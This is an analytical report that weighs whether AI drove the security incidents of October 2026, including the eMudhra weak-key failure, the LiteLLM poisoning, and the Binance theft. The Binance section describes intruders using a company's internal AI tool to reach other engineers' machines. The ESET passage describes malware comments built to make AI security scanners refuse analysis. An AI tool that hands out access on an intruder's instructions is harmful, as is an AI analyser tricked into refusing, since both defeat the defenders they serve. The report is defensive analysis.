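Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm that a bank's website really belongs to the bank. A certificate authority is a company that checks who controls a site and then signs a certificate for it. Browsers carry a short list of trusted root certificates. The authorities rarely use those roots directly and do their everyday signing with intermediate certificates, which are signed with the roots. A browser accepts any website certificate that one of these intermediates has signed.

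Each intermediate has a private key (a secret number that the authority uses for signing) and a public key (which anyone can use to check the signatures). Someone who learns the private key can sign a certificate for any website, and the signature will be valid.

eMudhra's private keys should have been random numbers about 116 digits long. Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, quoted an Ars Technica report that listed the eight actual keys: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The odds of a random key falling below 256 even once are so tiny that bad luck can't explain it.

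shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, explained why such a key is easy to guess. The public key comes from a fixed starting point that everyone knows, G, added to itself as many times as the private key says. ("Adding" here is a special operation on the points of a curve.) If the private key is 4, the public key is G + G + G + G. Working backwards is normally hopeless because there are far too many numbers to try, but with eMudhra's keys it took at most 237 attempts. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second. He didn't need to break into eMudhra, because every certificate contains its public key.

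An attacker with a forged certificate still has to get between the victim and the real site, for example by running the Wi-Fi network or controlling a country's telecoms. *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an early assessment that the most immediate threat was to users of VPNs (services that route traffic through an encrypted connection) in countries whose governments are likely to intercept traffic. *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency found two of the eight certificates were for signing programs, not websites. With those keys, an attacker could also have made malware look like a trusted company's product.

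eMudhra blamed its own procedure. By its account, which shenetworks summarised, staff changed their usual key-making routine in April 2025 so that they could test moving keys to other data centres. A bug in the test produced a second, weak set of keys with names almost identical to the real ones, and the weak keys went into the certificates.

A month later, the company had a clear warning when it published lists of cancelled certificates for six of the intermediates. It had signed the lists with the strong keys, but the signatures failed because the intermediates' certificates contained the weak ones. Staff cleared the error by signing the lists again with the weak keys. Two independent audits missed the mistake, which remained until October 2026, Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. AI had nothing to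 do with any of this, so the only open question is whether it helped someone notice the mistake.

### Whether AI found the weak keys

A researcher known as Wayne reported the keys on 17 October. (Foster credited a member of the forum Something Awful, who may well be the same person.) Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Wayne proved his claim by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, received the report at 20:06 UTC, and Firefox was blocking the certificates by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

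The belief that Wayne used AI rests largely on his remark that he had been "playing with some new toys". shenetworks took the toys to be an AI model and asked him to name it. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) contains a second hint. Hanno develops badkeys, a program that looks for weak cryptographic keys. On the day of the eMudhra report, Wayne also reported some minor but real bugs in badkeys to him, and Hanno thought Wayne had probably found them with AI tools. This is a guess about a different piece of work.

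Hanno wrote that a different key-checking tool found the eMudhra keys. The most likely candidate is paranoid_crypto, which two cryptographers at Google had developed by 2022. Hanno regretted overlooking its checks for keys of this type. An AI model might have suggested running the tool or written the code around it, but the check itself seems to have been ordinary software.

Hanno's own near miss is better evidence that nobody needed AI to find eMudhra's key. In November 2025, eleven months before Wayne's report, a contributor suggested that badkeys should look for very small private keys. Hanno wrote a script that generated the keys for every value up to 16, so he already had eMudhra's key of 4 on his laptop. If he had added the script's output to his list of known bad keys, his regular automatic scans of a public collection of certificate authorities' certificates would have caught eMudhra's.

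Instead, he looked for a more elegant method that could detect many more small keys. An expert suggested one to him, but it was too complicated to implement quickly, and he spent the following months mostly on other weak keys. AI could plausibly help here, because a coding model can often turn a known method into a working program in an afternoon. Many security checks are probably sitting on someone's to-do list. If AI gets people to finish them, people will find many old mistakes quickly, including some that were never hard to find.

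### Whether anyone used the keys

Anyone could have worked out the keys at any time in the 18 months before browsers blocked the certificates. *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites* (Geller, 2026) is therefore too reassuring when it says browsers blocked them before hackers could use them. eMudhra's chairman said no compromise or data breach had resulted, but the company is in a poor position to know, because a forger would have done the work on their own computer and left no trace at eMudhra.

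Some browsers accept a certificate only if it appears in a public log, so a forger who wanted to fool them would have had to leave a public record. Chrome found no logged website certificates from the weak intermediates before its block, which makes large-scale use against its users very unlikely. Many phone apps, household devices and command-line tools don't check the logs, so misuse there could have gone unnoticed. India's technology ministry complained of "fear mongering" on social media. That is reasonable if it meant claims of actual attacks, but the weakness of the keys was serious.

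The known harm is the cleanup work. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates need replacing, and it is leaving the website certificate business, which brought in only 1% of its revenue. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quoted, expected the cleanup to be bigger than the one after Heartbleed, because so many devices and programs carry their own copy of the list of trusted roots. Even on Macs, Apple's block didn't cover some command-line tools. The weak intermediates weren't due to expire until April 2040, so a machine that never gets an update could trust them until then.

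### GoDaddy's 400,000 certificates

The same week, GoDaddy, a large seller of web addresses and certificates, cancelled about 400,000 certificates, though no attackers were involved. The published counts differ slightly between Ahmed (2026), *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*, and Antipov (2026), *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (roughly, "403,643 certificates in the bin"). Antipov blamed a mistake in GoDaddy's documentation.

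The certificates didn't match the policy GoDaddy had published for them, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2026), an entry in the public tracker where certificate authorities report their failures. An authority has to follow its own published policy, and when it doesn't, it usually has to cancel the certificates, even if they are secure. The rule is strict because browsers can only trust authorities that do what they have promised, and eMudhra had just shown what can happen when staff explain away a mismatch.

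The two cases weren't connected, though their timing made them look that way. Mozilla numbers its tracker entries in order. GoDaddy's report is number 2082703, and a second *GoDaddy* entry (2026), about the company's delay in cancelling the certificates, is number 2083191. eMudhra's is number 2083449, so GoDaddy had reported both its error and its delay before the eMudhra entry was opened. The companies also made different mistakes, and a clerical error can be explained without AI.

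Visitors to a site would have seen a security warning until its owner replaced the cancelled certificate. Some of the Gibraltar government's websites were affected. GoDaddy cancelled more than 13 times as many certificates as eMudhra expected its customers to replace, although eMudhra's mistake was far more dangerous. The total number of cancelled certificates is therefore a poor measure of how bad October was, because most were cancelled over paperwork problems.

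### Deliberate tampering

Attackers obtained false certificates that month, though not through eMudhra or GoDaddy. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*, that hackers had hijacked three country-code domains, the endings that mark a web address as belonging to a country. Certificate authorities normally issue a certificate to whoever can show control of an address. Someone who takes over a country's ending can pass that test for the sites under it, and the authority will sign the certificate in good faith. This attack doesn't require a weak key, and it became public more than a week before Wayne's report. It isn't established how the attackers took over the domains or whether AI helped them.

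The harmful code in the LiteLLM case came through the project's official channels, so the case involved no forged certificate. Foster listed it among the month's vulnerabilities, but attackers had added the code deliberately. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, reported that they added it to version 1.107.0 on PyPI and Docker, two services from which developers download software. The code searched for and stole passwords to cloud accounts, developers' secrets and keys to AI services. At least ten security companies published analyses of it.

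A poisoned version does less damage the sooner somebody removes it. If one is available for two hours, a company whose systems fetch the newest version once a day at a random time has about an 8% chance of fetching it. Companies that stay with one version until somebody has checked the next are at much less risk. Cimpanu named no victims, but any machine that ran the bad version may have exposed every secret it could reach, and its owner might not find out until a thief uses one.

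This was LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026, after an earlier attack that spread through a security tool called Trivy. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it handles applications' keys to paid AI services, and a thief with such a key can run expensive models at the owner's expense. The hosting company Railway suspected that its own breach that week was part of a larger wave of attacks on AI providers, and it asked those providers to cancel its customers' keys. Access to AI was clearly worth stealing in these cases, but there is no evidence either way on whether attackers also used AI to compromise LiteLLM.

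The Claude Code extension can cause the same confusion, because an AI company's name is in the headline. The extension connects Anthropic's programming tool to code editors. Foster reported that the official extension offered to users of the Cursor editor had been installing "a persistent SSH backdoor" on Mac, Windows and Linux machines. SSH is the standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and a "persistent" backdoor remains after a restart. Lasting access to a programmer's computer is valuable because the computer often holds passwords for the systems the programmer works on.

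Foster didn't identify the attackers, the people who noticed the backdoor or anyone harmed by it. The tampering may have worked simply because people trust an official product. The case is not evidence that Claude attacked its users or that AI wrote the backdoor.

There is also some reason to doubt that AI is behind an attack when nobody has shown it. The security firm ESET had not noticed AI substantially changing the work of state-linked hacking groups in the six months ending in September. Cimpanu thought this matched other reports from the industry, though he expected it to change as the tools improve. ESET's finding is only a rough guide to October, because it covers an earlier period and nobody has shown that the people who tampered with LiteLLM work for a state. But it does mean that AI involvement was a poor default assumption just before the month began.

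Two other attacks show how much damage a compromised supplier can do, though they fall outside the nine because they were theft and extortion. Whittaker (2026) reported in *this week in security* that thieves took $2.5 million from users of the betting site Polymarket through another company's code on its website. A ransomware group called n0n got into more than 40 ports and shipping companies, apparently through a South Korean firm that supplies their software, and demanded $1.2 billion in total. Most of the victims refused to pay, and the group leaked their data. Whittaker and Cimpanu described these attacks without mentioning AI.

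### Flaws in Brotli, server firmware and Linux

Brotli is a library, code that other programs use to compress web pages so they download faster. A serious flaw in it matters because so much software includes it. Foster thought the flaw might have come from the fix for an earlier, undisclosed one. If so, the bug is recent and doesn't fit Mowshowitz's picture of old, neglected bugs becoming dangerous.

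Somebody may have used AI to find the original Brotli flaw, to write the faulty fix, or to find the new flaw, but none of these has been established. It also has not been established that attackers have used the new flaw. Its website calls it Broccoli2Shell, in the style of PHP2Shell, which suggests that it can lead to remote code execution. As with the PHP flaws, the name does not indicate how often an attack works.

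The suspected origin does suggest a drawback of finding flaws faster. Suppose one security fix in 100 introduces a serious new flaw. A project that makes 20 security fixes a year will add a serious flaw about once every five years. If AI leads to so many reports that the project has to make 200 fixes a year, it will add about two serious flaws a year. The software still gets safer overall, because the other 198 fixes only remove flaws. But the new flaws are in the latest version, which the most careful users install first.

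The server firmware flaw sounds worse than the others. Firmware is the software built into a machine that starts it up and loads the operating system. In the Ars Technica report that Foster quoted, Dan Goodin wrote that the flaw threatened "most servers on planet Earth". It is in the part of the firmware that handles ICMP, a protocol computers use to test connections and report errors. An attacker who exploits it can run code before the operating system and its defences have started, and security software that runs later may have trouble detecting that code.

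Like PHP's 70%, "most servers" counts the machines that contain the flaw. An attacker also has to reach the firmware's own networking code, which many servers use only briefly while starting up, if at all, so probably far fewer machines are open to attack from the internet. Firmware fixes are also slow, because owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to provide one and then restart the machine, so the flaw could remain useful to attackers for years. Foster's account leaves open who discovered the flaw and whether anyone has been attacked.

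Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had two separate problems. One was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, in its handling of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Foster described it as exploitable over the network. Such bugs are often hard to exploit reliably because the attacker has to get the timing right. AI agents can do repetitive testing at low cost, which makes it reasonable to ask whether AI found this flaw but doesn't show that it did.

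The other problem was the batch of Linux flaws that Silcock had described as going to the wrong group chat. Foster said it was a public mailing list, and both agreed that the flaws were sent there before the fixes were ready. Whoever found the flaws, a person apparently exposed them by mistake. The effect was much like that of the PHP leak, because attackers could start work while users had no fix to install. Private reporting depends on people sending every message to the right address, and they will make more of these mistakes if AI greatly increases the number of reports.

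Security advisories usually credit the person who reported a flaw but often don't mention the tools that person used. To show that AI found any of these four flaws, the finders would have to give dated accounts of their work, as Calif and Wiz did for PHP. If AI turned out to have found several of them, the case that AI is exposing flaws across the internet's basic software would be considerably stronger, since Linux and server firmware are at least as widespread as PHP.

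## Whether AI was behind the Binance theft, the Homeland Security leak and the Belarusian attack

The Binance theft, the Homeland Security leak and the Belarusian wiper attack have no known link to PHP, though they often appear on the same lists as the PHP flaws. AI involvement is documented only in the Binance theft, where the attackers misused an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

| Incident | When the attackers acted | When it became public | Main method | Known use of AI |
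|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | June to 29 October | 29 October | Fake job interview, tampered software, stolen credentials | Binance's own internal tool |
| Homeland Security leak | August | 28 October | Stolen login details, by the hackers' account | None |
| Belarusian wiper attack | Late May | 28 October | Data-wiping malware | None |

### How the attackers reached Binance's wallets

Binance keeps part of its customers' cryptocurrency in "hot wallets", which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. Moving money out of a wallet requires a signature made with its private key, and at Binance a signing service provides those signatures.

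Binance's *Security Incident Update*, dated 30 October, blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, which may have let attackers submit unauthorised withdrawals. The company had found no sign that a private key had leaked. The transfers carried genuine signatures, apparently because the attackers could get the signing service to approve them without having a key.

Whittaker asked how one employee's laptop could control billions of dollars. Binance's initial assessment, published on 3 November, partly answers this by saying that the attackers had worked their way through several engineers' computers over five months. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report with the loss in Singapore dollars, and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) both set out the sequence.

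The Binance theft began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops the company's wallets searched online for a programming tool and downloaded a tampered copy. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that an advertisement had put the tampered copy above the real one in the search results. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* identifies the tool as Homebrew, a popular program for installing other software. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

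In September they approached a second engineer, who was job hunting. *Binance Heist* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of the interviews from The Register, a technology news site. Someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer through a real job site. He then had a live video interview with a supposed personnel officer, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. His next interview was with the "chief executive" of the nonexistent company.

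Towards the end of that conversation, the chief executive told him to download a coding assignment. It contained malware, which ran on his work computer while he was setting the assignment up. The malware replaced part of an ordinary development tool with a malicious version and connected to a server the attackers controlled. Binance's security software didn't detect the malware immediately.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. One developer seems to have been the engineer they had targeted in June. Nine days later, they used the second developer's computer and credentials stolen from the first to run a malicious script against the signing service.

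Within four minutes the attackers had moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five hot wallets. They then took bitcoin and others, 11 currencies in all. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56 GMT, nearly four hours after the first, though most of the money went in the 20 minutes or so that the theft is usually said to have lasted. Binance moved to suspend withdrawals, but that wasn't enough by itself, because the attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account. The company had to build new procedures for revoking permissions while it was still losing money.

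None of these steps requires a flaw in PHP. EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026) reported on 31 October that investigators were also examining vulnerabilities in Binance's systems but hadn't confirmed that any played a part. One could still turn out to have done so. But the attackers had malware on an engineer's computer by September and took over the wallet developers' systems the day before the PHP patch. PHP issued its public warning on the day of the takeover, which is probably a coincidence.

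The weaknesses that people did identify were more ordinary. Tsai quoted a reader on the forum Hacker News who thought the engineer's use of a work computer for a job application mattered less than the "deployment token" on another engineer's machine. Anyone with such a token can put software onto the company's servers. The reader argued that in a company of Binance's size, only an automated build system should be able to do that. This is one anonymous person's reading of Binance's report, but it partly answers Whittaker's question.

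### The part played by AI

Many headlines mentioned the internal AI tool. The boldest was Landymore's (2026) *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. (Vibe coding means getting an AI model to write programs from plain-language instructions.) The headline might be partly right if the tool was a coding assistant, but "because" is too strong. The second engineer ran the malware because a fake employer asked him to, and the same trick would have worked on someone who wrote all their code by hand.

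Constantin writes in her opening sentence that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. But in her account of the sequence, the tool helped them one step earlier, when they got from one engineer's computer to two others. They then moved the money using an ordinary script and stolen credentials.

Such a tool could help an intruder because companies let internal AI tools read their code, search their documents and run commands. Someone who controls an employee's computer can give the tool instructions in that employee's name. If the tool can reach machines that the employee can't, the intruder can reach them too. This would be privilege escalation without a software flaw, since the tool would be working as its owners had set it up. It isn't established that this happened at Binance, but it would fit the view of the expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk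 from its own AI tools, expert says*.

It's hard to say whether the theft would have failed without the tool. Skilled intruders were moving from computer to computer inside company networks long before companies had AI tools, so the thieves might well have found another route. But they had been on the second engineer's computer since September and didn't take over the wallet developers' systems until 20 October, which may mean they hadn't found an easier route. The tool probably made the theft faster or simpler.

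Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), on a small business site, points out that Binance's report doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The report doesn't rule out smaller uses of AI either. Binance called the interviews more advanced and deceptive than earlier approaches of this kind. The attackers could have used AI to produce the photos, the malware or even the face on the video call, but a good programmer and an actor could have done the same without it.

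The way the money was laundered has also made it look as if AI was involved. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) described thousands of seemingly automated transactions that swapped the stolen coins and hid where they came from. But a fixed list of rules, such as "split this sum into ten and exchange each part", would be enough to do much of this work without AI.

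A better example of an AI-assisted break-in from the same month is the one at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which disclosed that an attacker had used AI agents to get into its internal network. *Game devs are being extorted with AI game-cloning threats* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of access to customer details or investigation data, and that it denied any connection to the Binance theft. The break-in seems to have had too little effect to make a list of October's biggest incidents, so the month's largest losses were probably the wrong place to look for AI.

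Binance is the main source for nearly all of this, and it has an interest in how the theft is described. Uren (2026), in *The Ritual Bitcoin Sacrifices Will Continue Until Security Improves*, quotes the company's description of a "sophisticated multi-stage campaign", which reflects better on Binance than saying that an engineer ran a stranger's code on a work computer. Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reported on 24 November that the exchange had hired Mandiant and two other security firms to review its procedures. Their findings could still change what is known about the AI tool.

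Binance had rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials by the time it published its assessment, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). The company also promised to spend more on AI that detects attacks and to work with leading AI companies. Limiting what its existing AI tool can access might do as much good and would be cheaper.

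### The attribution to North Korea

On 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI issued an alert that held North Korea responsible. Radcliffe quotes the alert in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI attributed the theft to a campaign it calls TraderTraitor, which US authorities had already linked to several other large cryptocurrency thefts. They say these thefts help to pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. North Korea has denied the accusation.

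The attribution seems fairly safe. The tracing companies TRM Labs and Elliptic, which can follow stolen cryptocurrency because most transfers are recorded in public, also pointed to North Korea. What happened to the second engineer also closely resembles an earlier campaign by the same group, which Unit 42 had described. The group approached cryptocurrency developers on LinkedIn, posed as employers and sent them malware disguised as coding challenges, which infected their computers when they ran the project.

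The central trick, a fake job interview, was old. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had been warning about such interviews for years. ESET (2026) reported that another North Korean group, DeceptiveDevelopment, had moved on from them to tampering with software that developers share.

Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If that figure is right, the attackers failed dozens of times but needed only one success. AI could make the most difference in future thefts by allowing more attempts. Interviewing one engineer over several rounds takes a criminal a lot of time, which limits how many engineers a group can approach. An AI model that could hold the conversations would remove most of that limit. There's no evidence that one did so in the Binance theft.

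### How much the thieves kept

The thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, more than in any earlier cryptocurrency theft. They kept much less, because some cryptocurrencies can be frozen. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can block the tokens at a particular address, which makes them useless to the holder. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the FBI saw the thieves converting their takings mainly into ether.

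Tsai quotes early figures from the cryptocurrency critic Molly White. She counted at least $5.5 billion in liquid assets, meaning ones that the thieves could sell without much trouble, and listed what various organisations had frozen:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Liquid assets stolen | 5.500 |
| Frozen by Tether, a stablecoin issuer | −1.567 |
| Frozen by Circle, another issuer | −0.800 |
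| Frozen by World Liberty Financial, a third issuer | −0.027 |
| Frozen on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum | −0.031 |
| Left with the thieves | about 3.1 |

That result is within her range of $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion, but it is rough because the first two figures are minimums and the Circle figure is approximate.

By 3 November Binance put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion. That leaves $3.49 billion of the full $6.34 billion, or $2.65 billion if only White's figure of $5.5 billion for liquid assets is counted. The other $0.84 billion is in less liquid tokens, which the thieves may never sell at anything near the quoted price. On 6 November Uren put the money that can't be frozen at $3.25 billion, mostly bitcoin and ether. About $3 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the thieves got away with.

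It isn't clear that the recoveries grew after the first day. On 30 October, Binance had already reported about $3 billion frozen, slightly more than the later figure. Market prices had probably moved in the meantime, and a hurried early total may have been too high. The issuers also still have to return the frozen money.

Customers shouldn't lose anything if Binance keeps its promise to cover the losses. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that Richard Teng, one of Binance's chief executives, said the company had replaced 98% of the affected assets, which is different from recovering them from the thieves. According to White, Binance's emergency fund held around $1.3 billion, so even if every frozen token comes back, the company has to find roughly $2 billion elsewhere.

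Mark's headline about billions in damages every day still looks exaggerated, though a little less so after the theft, since Binance lost billions on 29 October. Mark was counting over ten days, and $6.3 billion over that period averages about $630 million a day, nearly all of it from one company.

### The Homeland Security leak

The Department of Homeland Security includes CISA and the main US border and immigration agencies. A website that publishes leaked material released the records of more than 41,000 of the department's employees and contractors. Starks (2026), in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*, identified the source as a hacktivist group (hackers with a political aim) that calls itself the Department of Peace.

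The records came from Okta's single sign-on service, which lets employees log in once and then open many systems without typing another password. To do this, the service has to store who each employee is and which systems they may use. The leaked data contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and Tech Times UK's *41,000 US Homeland Security Workers Exposed in Major Hack* (2026) reported that it also referred to access groups linked to sensitive systems and operations.

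Membership of such a group can reveal what someone does, even when the job is secret. *A severe operational failure* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security experts warned of a direct risk to the physical safety of undercover staff. Thieves have stolen many larger sets of names and phone numbers, but few that could get the people listed hurt, so this leak is more serious than its size suggests.

According to Kelly, the hackers claimed they got in with compromised user credentials, meaning a real person's login details. The department was still investigating on 30 October, so this is only the hackers' word. If it is true, they needed no flaw in PHP or anything else, and it doesn't follow that anyone broke into Okta itself. Somebody with a valid login may be able to look through a customer's directory much as an employee would.

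There is no known use of AI in this case. AI could have helped the hackers get the login, for instance by writing a message that tricked an employee into revealing it, but people have stolen passwords without AI for decades. If the hackers used a stolen password, that counts slightly against the idea that AI-discovered flaws were behind October's hacks, but one case is weak evidence about the rest of the month.

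The timing doesn't fit the idea either. According to Cimpanu, the hackers took the data in August, when the PHP flaws were still secret, and some of it dated back to 2011. The data came out in October, but the hackers and the website could have chosen almost any date to publish it.

The group's stated motive was retaliation. The headline of *DHS leak* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the hackers as saying "They have our information, so it's only fair". Immigration agencies hold a lot of data about private people, and the hackers presented the leak as treating the agencies the same way. This is a familiar political motive, and it would have been just as strong without any advance in AI.

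The White House's senior border official condemned the leak, and the department asked a domain registrar to take down a site that let people search the records, which worked briefly. The social network Bluesky also blocked links to the material, which its users argued about. These steps could do little to help the people in the records, since anyone could have copied the data beforehand.

Whittaker noted that the leak followed at least two other major breaches of US government personnel data, at the FBI and the Pentagon, and complained that the Trump administration had "gutted" CISA. It's unclear whether a stronger CISA would have stopped someone with a working login. But three breaches of the same kind are a better reason to examine how the government protects its staff records than to look for AI.

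### The Belarusian wiper attack

The Belarusian attack happened before October. ESET published its report on 28 October, but the report covers only April to September, and Antoniuk dates the attack to late May, about five months before it made the news.

The attackers belonged to a group better known for spying, which ESET calls FrostyNeighbor and others call GhostWriter. ESET's *Belarus-aligned FrostyNeighbor attacks Ukrainian government, again* (2026), published on 14 May, reported that the group had been targeting Ukrainian government organisations since March. The group's server checked who was connecting before it sent the final malware, so that people who weren't targets, including security researchers, would be less likely to get a copy.

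Later that month, the group used a wiper against a Ukrainian manufacturer important to the country's transport sector. ESET called this the first destructive attack by a Belarus-aligned group that it had documented in Europe. Cimpanu shortened this to the first such attack ever, which goes slightly beyond the evidence, because ESET can only report what it has seen. By his count, Belarus is only the sixth country known to have carried out a wiper attack.

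ESET couldn't tell whether the group wiped the machines to cause damage or just to destroy the traces of an espionage operation. If it was destroying traces, the attack would be less of a change than it appears, since the group would still have been spying. The manufacturer lost its data either way, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting what the group will do next. ESET thought other Belarusian groups might follow the example.

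ESET attributed the Belarusian attack to the war. It had seen Belarusian groups choosing targets that matter to Russia, and it described them as "cyberproxies or force multipliers" for Russian intelligence. The groups with a long record of destructive attacks on Ukraine had been on the Russian side. A change in AI isn't needed to explain why an ally of Russia would attack a Ukrainian transport supplier in the fifth year of a full-scale war.

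The PHP flaws are also an unlikely explanation, because the attack came in May, about two months before Calif began its audit. To use them, the group would have needed an exploit that nobody else is known to have had at the time.

ESET looked for AI in the groups' work, so its report is more useful here than most of the news coverage. It found several groups using AI to speed up tedious jobs, such as writing malware or building decoy websites. In some cases a model drafted the code and a person then adapted it by hand. One Russia-aligned group hid a request for nuclear weapon instructions in a comment in its malicious code, apparently to make AI security tools refuse to analyse the file, as they are trained to refuse such requests.

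These are real uses of AI by state hackers, but ESET's summary of the attack didn't tie any of them to the wiper, and ESET didn't think AI had substantially changed these groups' work. It said it couldn't measure how automated some operations were, but it did see people typing commands during break-ins. An attack that a model ran from start to finish might not look any different to an outside observer, so ESET's evidence is good but not conclusive.

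### What the three share with the PHP flaws

Attackers using PHP2Shell needed no account, whereas those at Binance went through employees' computers and those at Homeland Security apparently logged in as an authorised user. Installing the PHP patch would not have stopped either of these two break-ins. Organisations also needed better control of passwords and permissions, though that alone would not have protected an unpatched web server.

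The intruders in both the firewall attacks and the Binance theft started with limited access and then gained more. This similarity is only weak evidence of a common cause, because most serious break-ins develop this way.

Hinchcliffe's common condition, that attacks are getting cheaper much faster than trust is, fits PHP well. The part about cost fits Binance badly, since that theft took months of work and a fictitious company. The part about trust fits better, because the engineer trusted a recruiter and the signing service trusted a developer's computer. But swindlers relied on misplaced trust long before computers, and it doesn't explain why these events would coincide in October 2026. They mostly didn't, since two of the three attacks were over by the end of August.

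AI is the only specific thing that the PHP and Binance cases have in common, but it helped researchers exploit a bug in PHP and helped intruders spread between computers at Binance. Someone who expects a Hackening can fairly count both as ways AI makes computers less safe, and the second danger will grow as companies let such tools do more. But Mowshowitz described a different danger, which comes from neglected bugs. Binance could fix every bug in its software and still be robbed this way if an intruder on one engineer's computer can ask an AI tool for access to another's.

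## Whether October 2026 was the worst month on record

October 2026 set records on some measures but not on others. Reports of break-ins rose steeply in Japan, most of the security firms that Reuters surveyed were much busier than usual, and Binance suffered the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. But the NotPetya malware of June 2017 cost more, and several earlier incidents disrupted hospitals, ports and airlines far more.

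### The claim of 129 incidents in ten days

Mark's published count of 129 incidents in ten days, 21 of which would be among the biggest of a normal year, first appeared in a tweet, since the text mentions "my last tweet". Mark didn't say who wrote the tweet. Milinovich (2026) had already made a stronger claim on 22 October, writing in a personal blog post also called *Black October* that there had been several dozen attacks in two days, each bad enough to be the worst of a whole year. Unlike that post, the tweet includes a list of attacks, ranked by severity, so readers can check some of its claims.

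The tweet's author gave no cutoff for "among the biggest" and didn't say which year counted as normal. If the phrase means the top 20 incidents of a year, an average ten-day stretch contains about half of one, and 21 would be nearly 40 times the usual number. If it means the top 300, an average stretch contains about eight, and 21 is less than three times the usual number.

The entries also aren't the same kind of thing. Only five of the first ten describe particular attacks on victims:

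- the Binance theft
- the takeover of official air-raid alert apps in Ukraine and Russia
- the Japanese data leaks
- a Chinese campaign in which, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, AI agents helped to break into about 140 organisations
- the theft of personal data on 750,000 people in Moldova

Three others are a flaw in Linux and two demonstrations of what AI models can do to web browsers and other software. Another is a set of 220 million Vietnamese airline records that researchers found exposed online in June. The last is a general report from Google that criminals and spies are using AI hacking agents. The entries also vary in size, from the single Linux bug to the Japanese entry, which counts 830 separate reports as one "incident".

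The total of 129 is believable but not especially high. Paolo Passeri, who has long tracked cyberattacks on his website Hackmageddon, counted 438 confirmed incidents for the whole month in *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026). That averages 141 every ten days.

The claim of billions in damage a day has even less support. At $2 billion a day, ten days of damage would total $20 billion. Binance accounts for $6.3 billion of that, so the other 128 entries would have to average about $107 million each. Of the first ten entries, only Binance has a dollar loss listed, and the lab tests presumably cost nothing beyond the researchers' computing bills. The list is a useful collection of news, but it can't show that October was a record.

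### Reports to Japan's privacy regulator

Japan has a much better count. Companies there must tell the Personal Information Protection Commission about a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The commission published its totals for breaches by unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026) (roughly, "Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). The daily rates below are each total divided by the number of days.

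| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The October rate was about nine times the spring average and five times September's. The tweet that Mark copied gave the increase over September as nearly threefold, which is too low because its author compared half of October with all of September. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that companies filed only 1,256 such reports in the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day. So October was almost certainly the worst month for these reports since at least April 2025.

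One break-in can produce several reports, though. The commission warns that a company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same event. An attack on one cloud provider can therefore produce a report from every customer whose data it held. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Nippon.com, 2026) describes the largest example, a November attack on a service called KARTE that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each of them reported it, the attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

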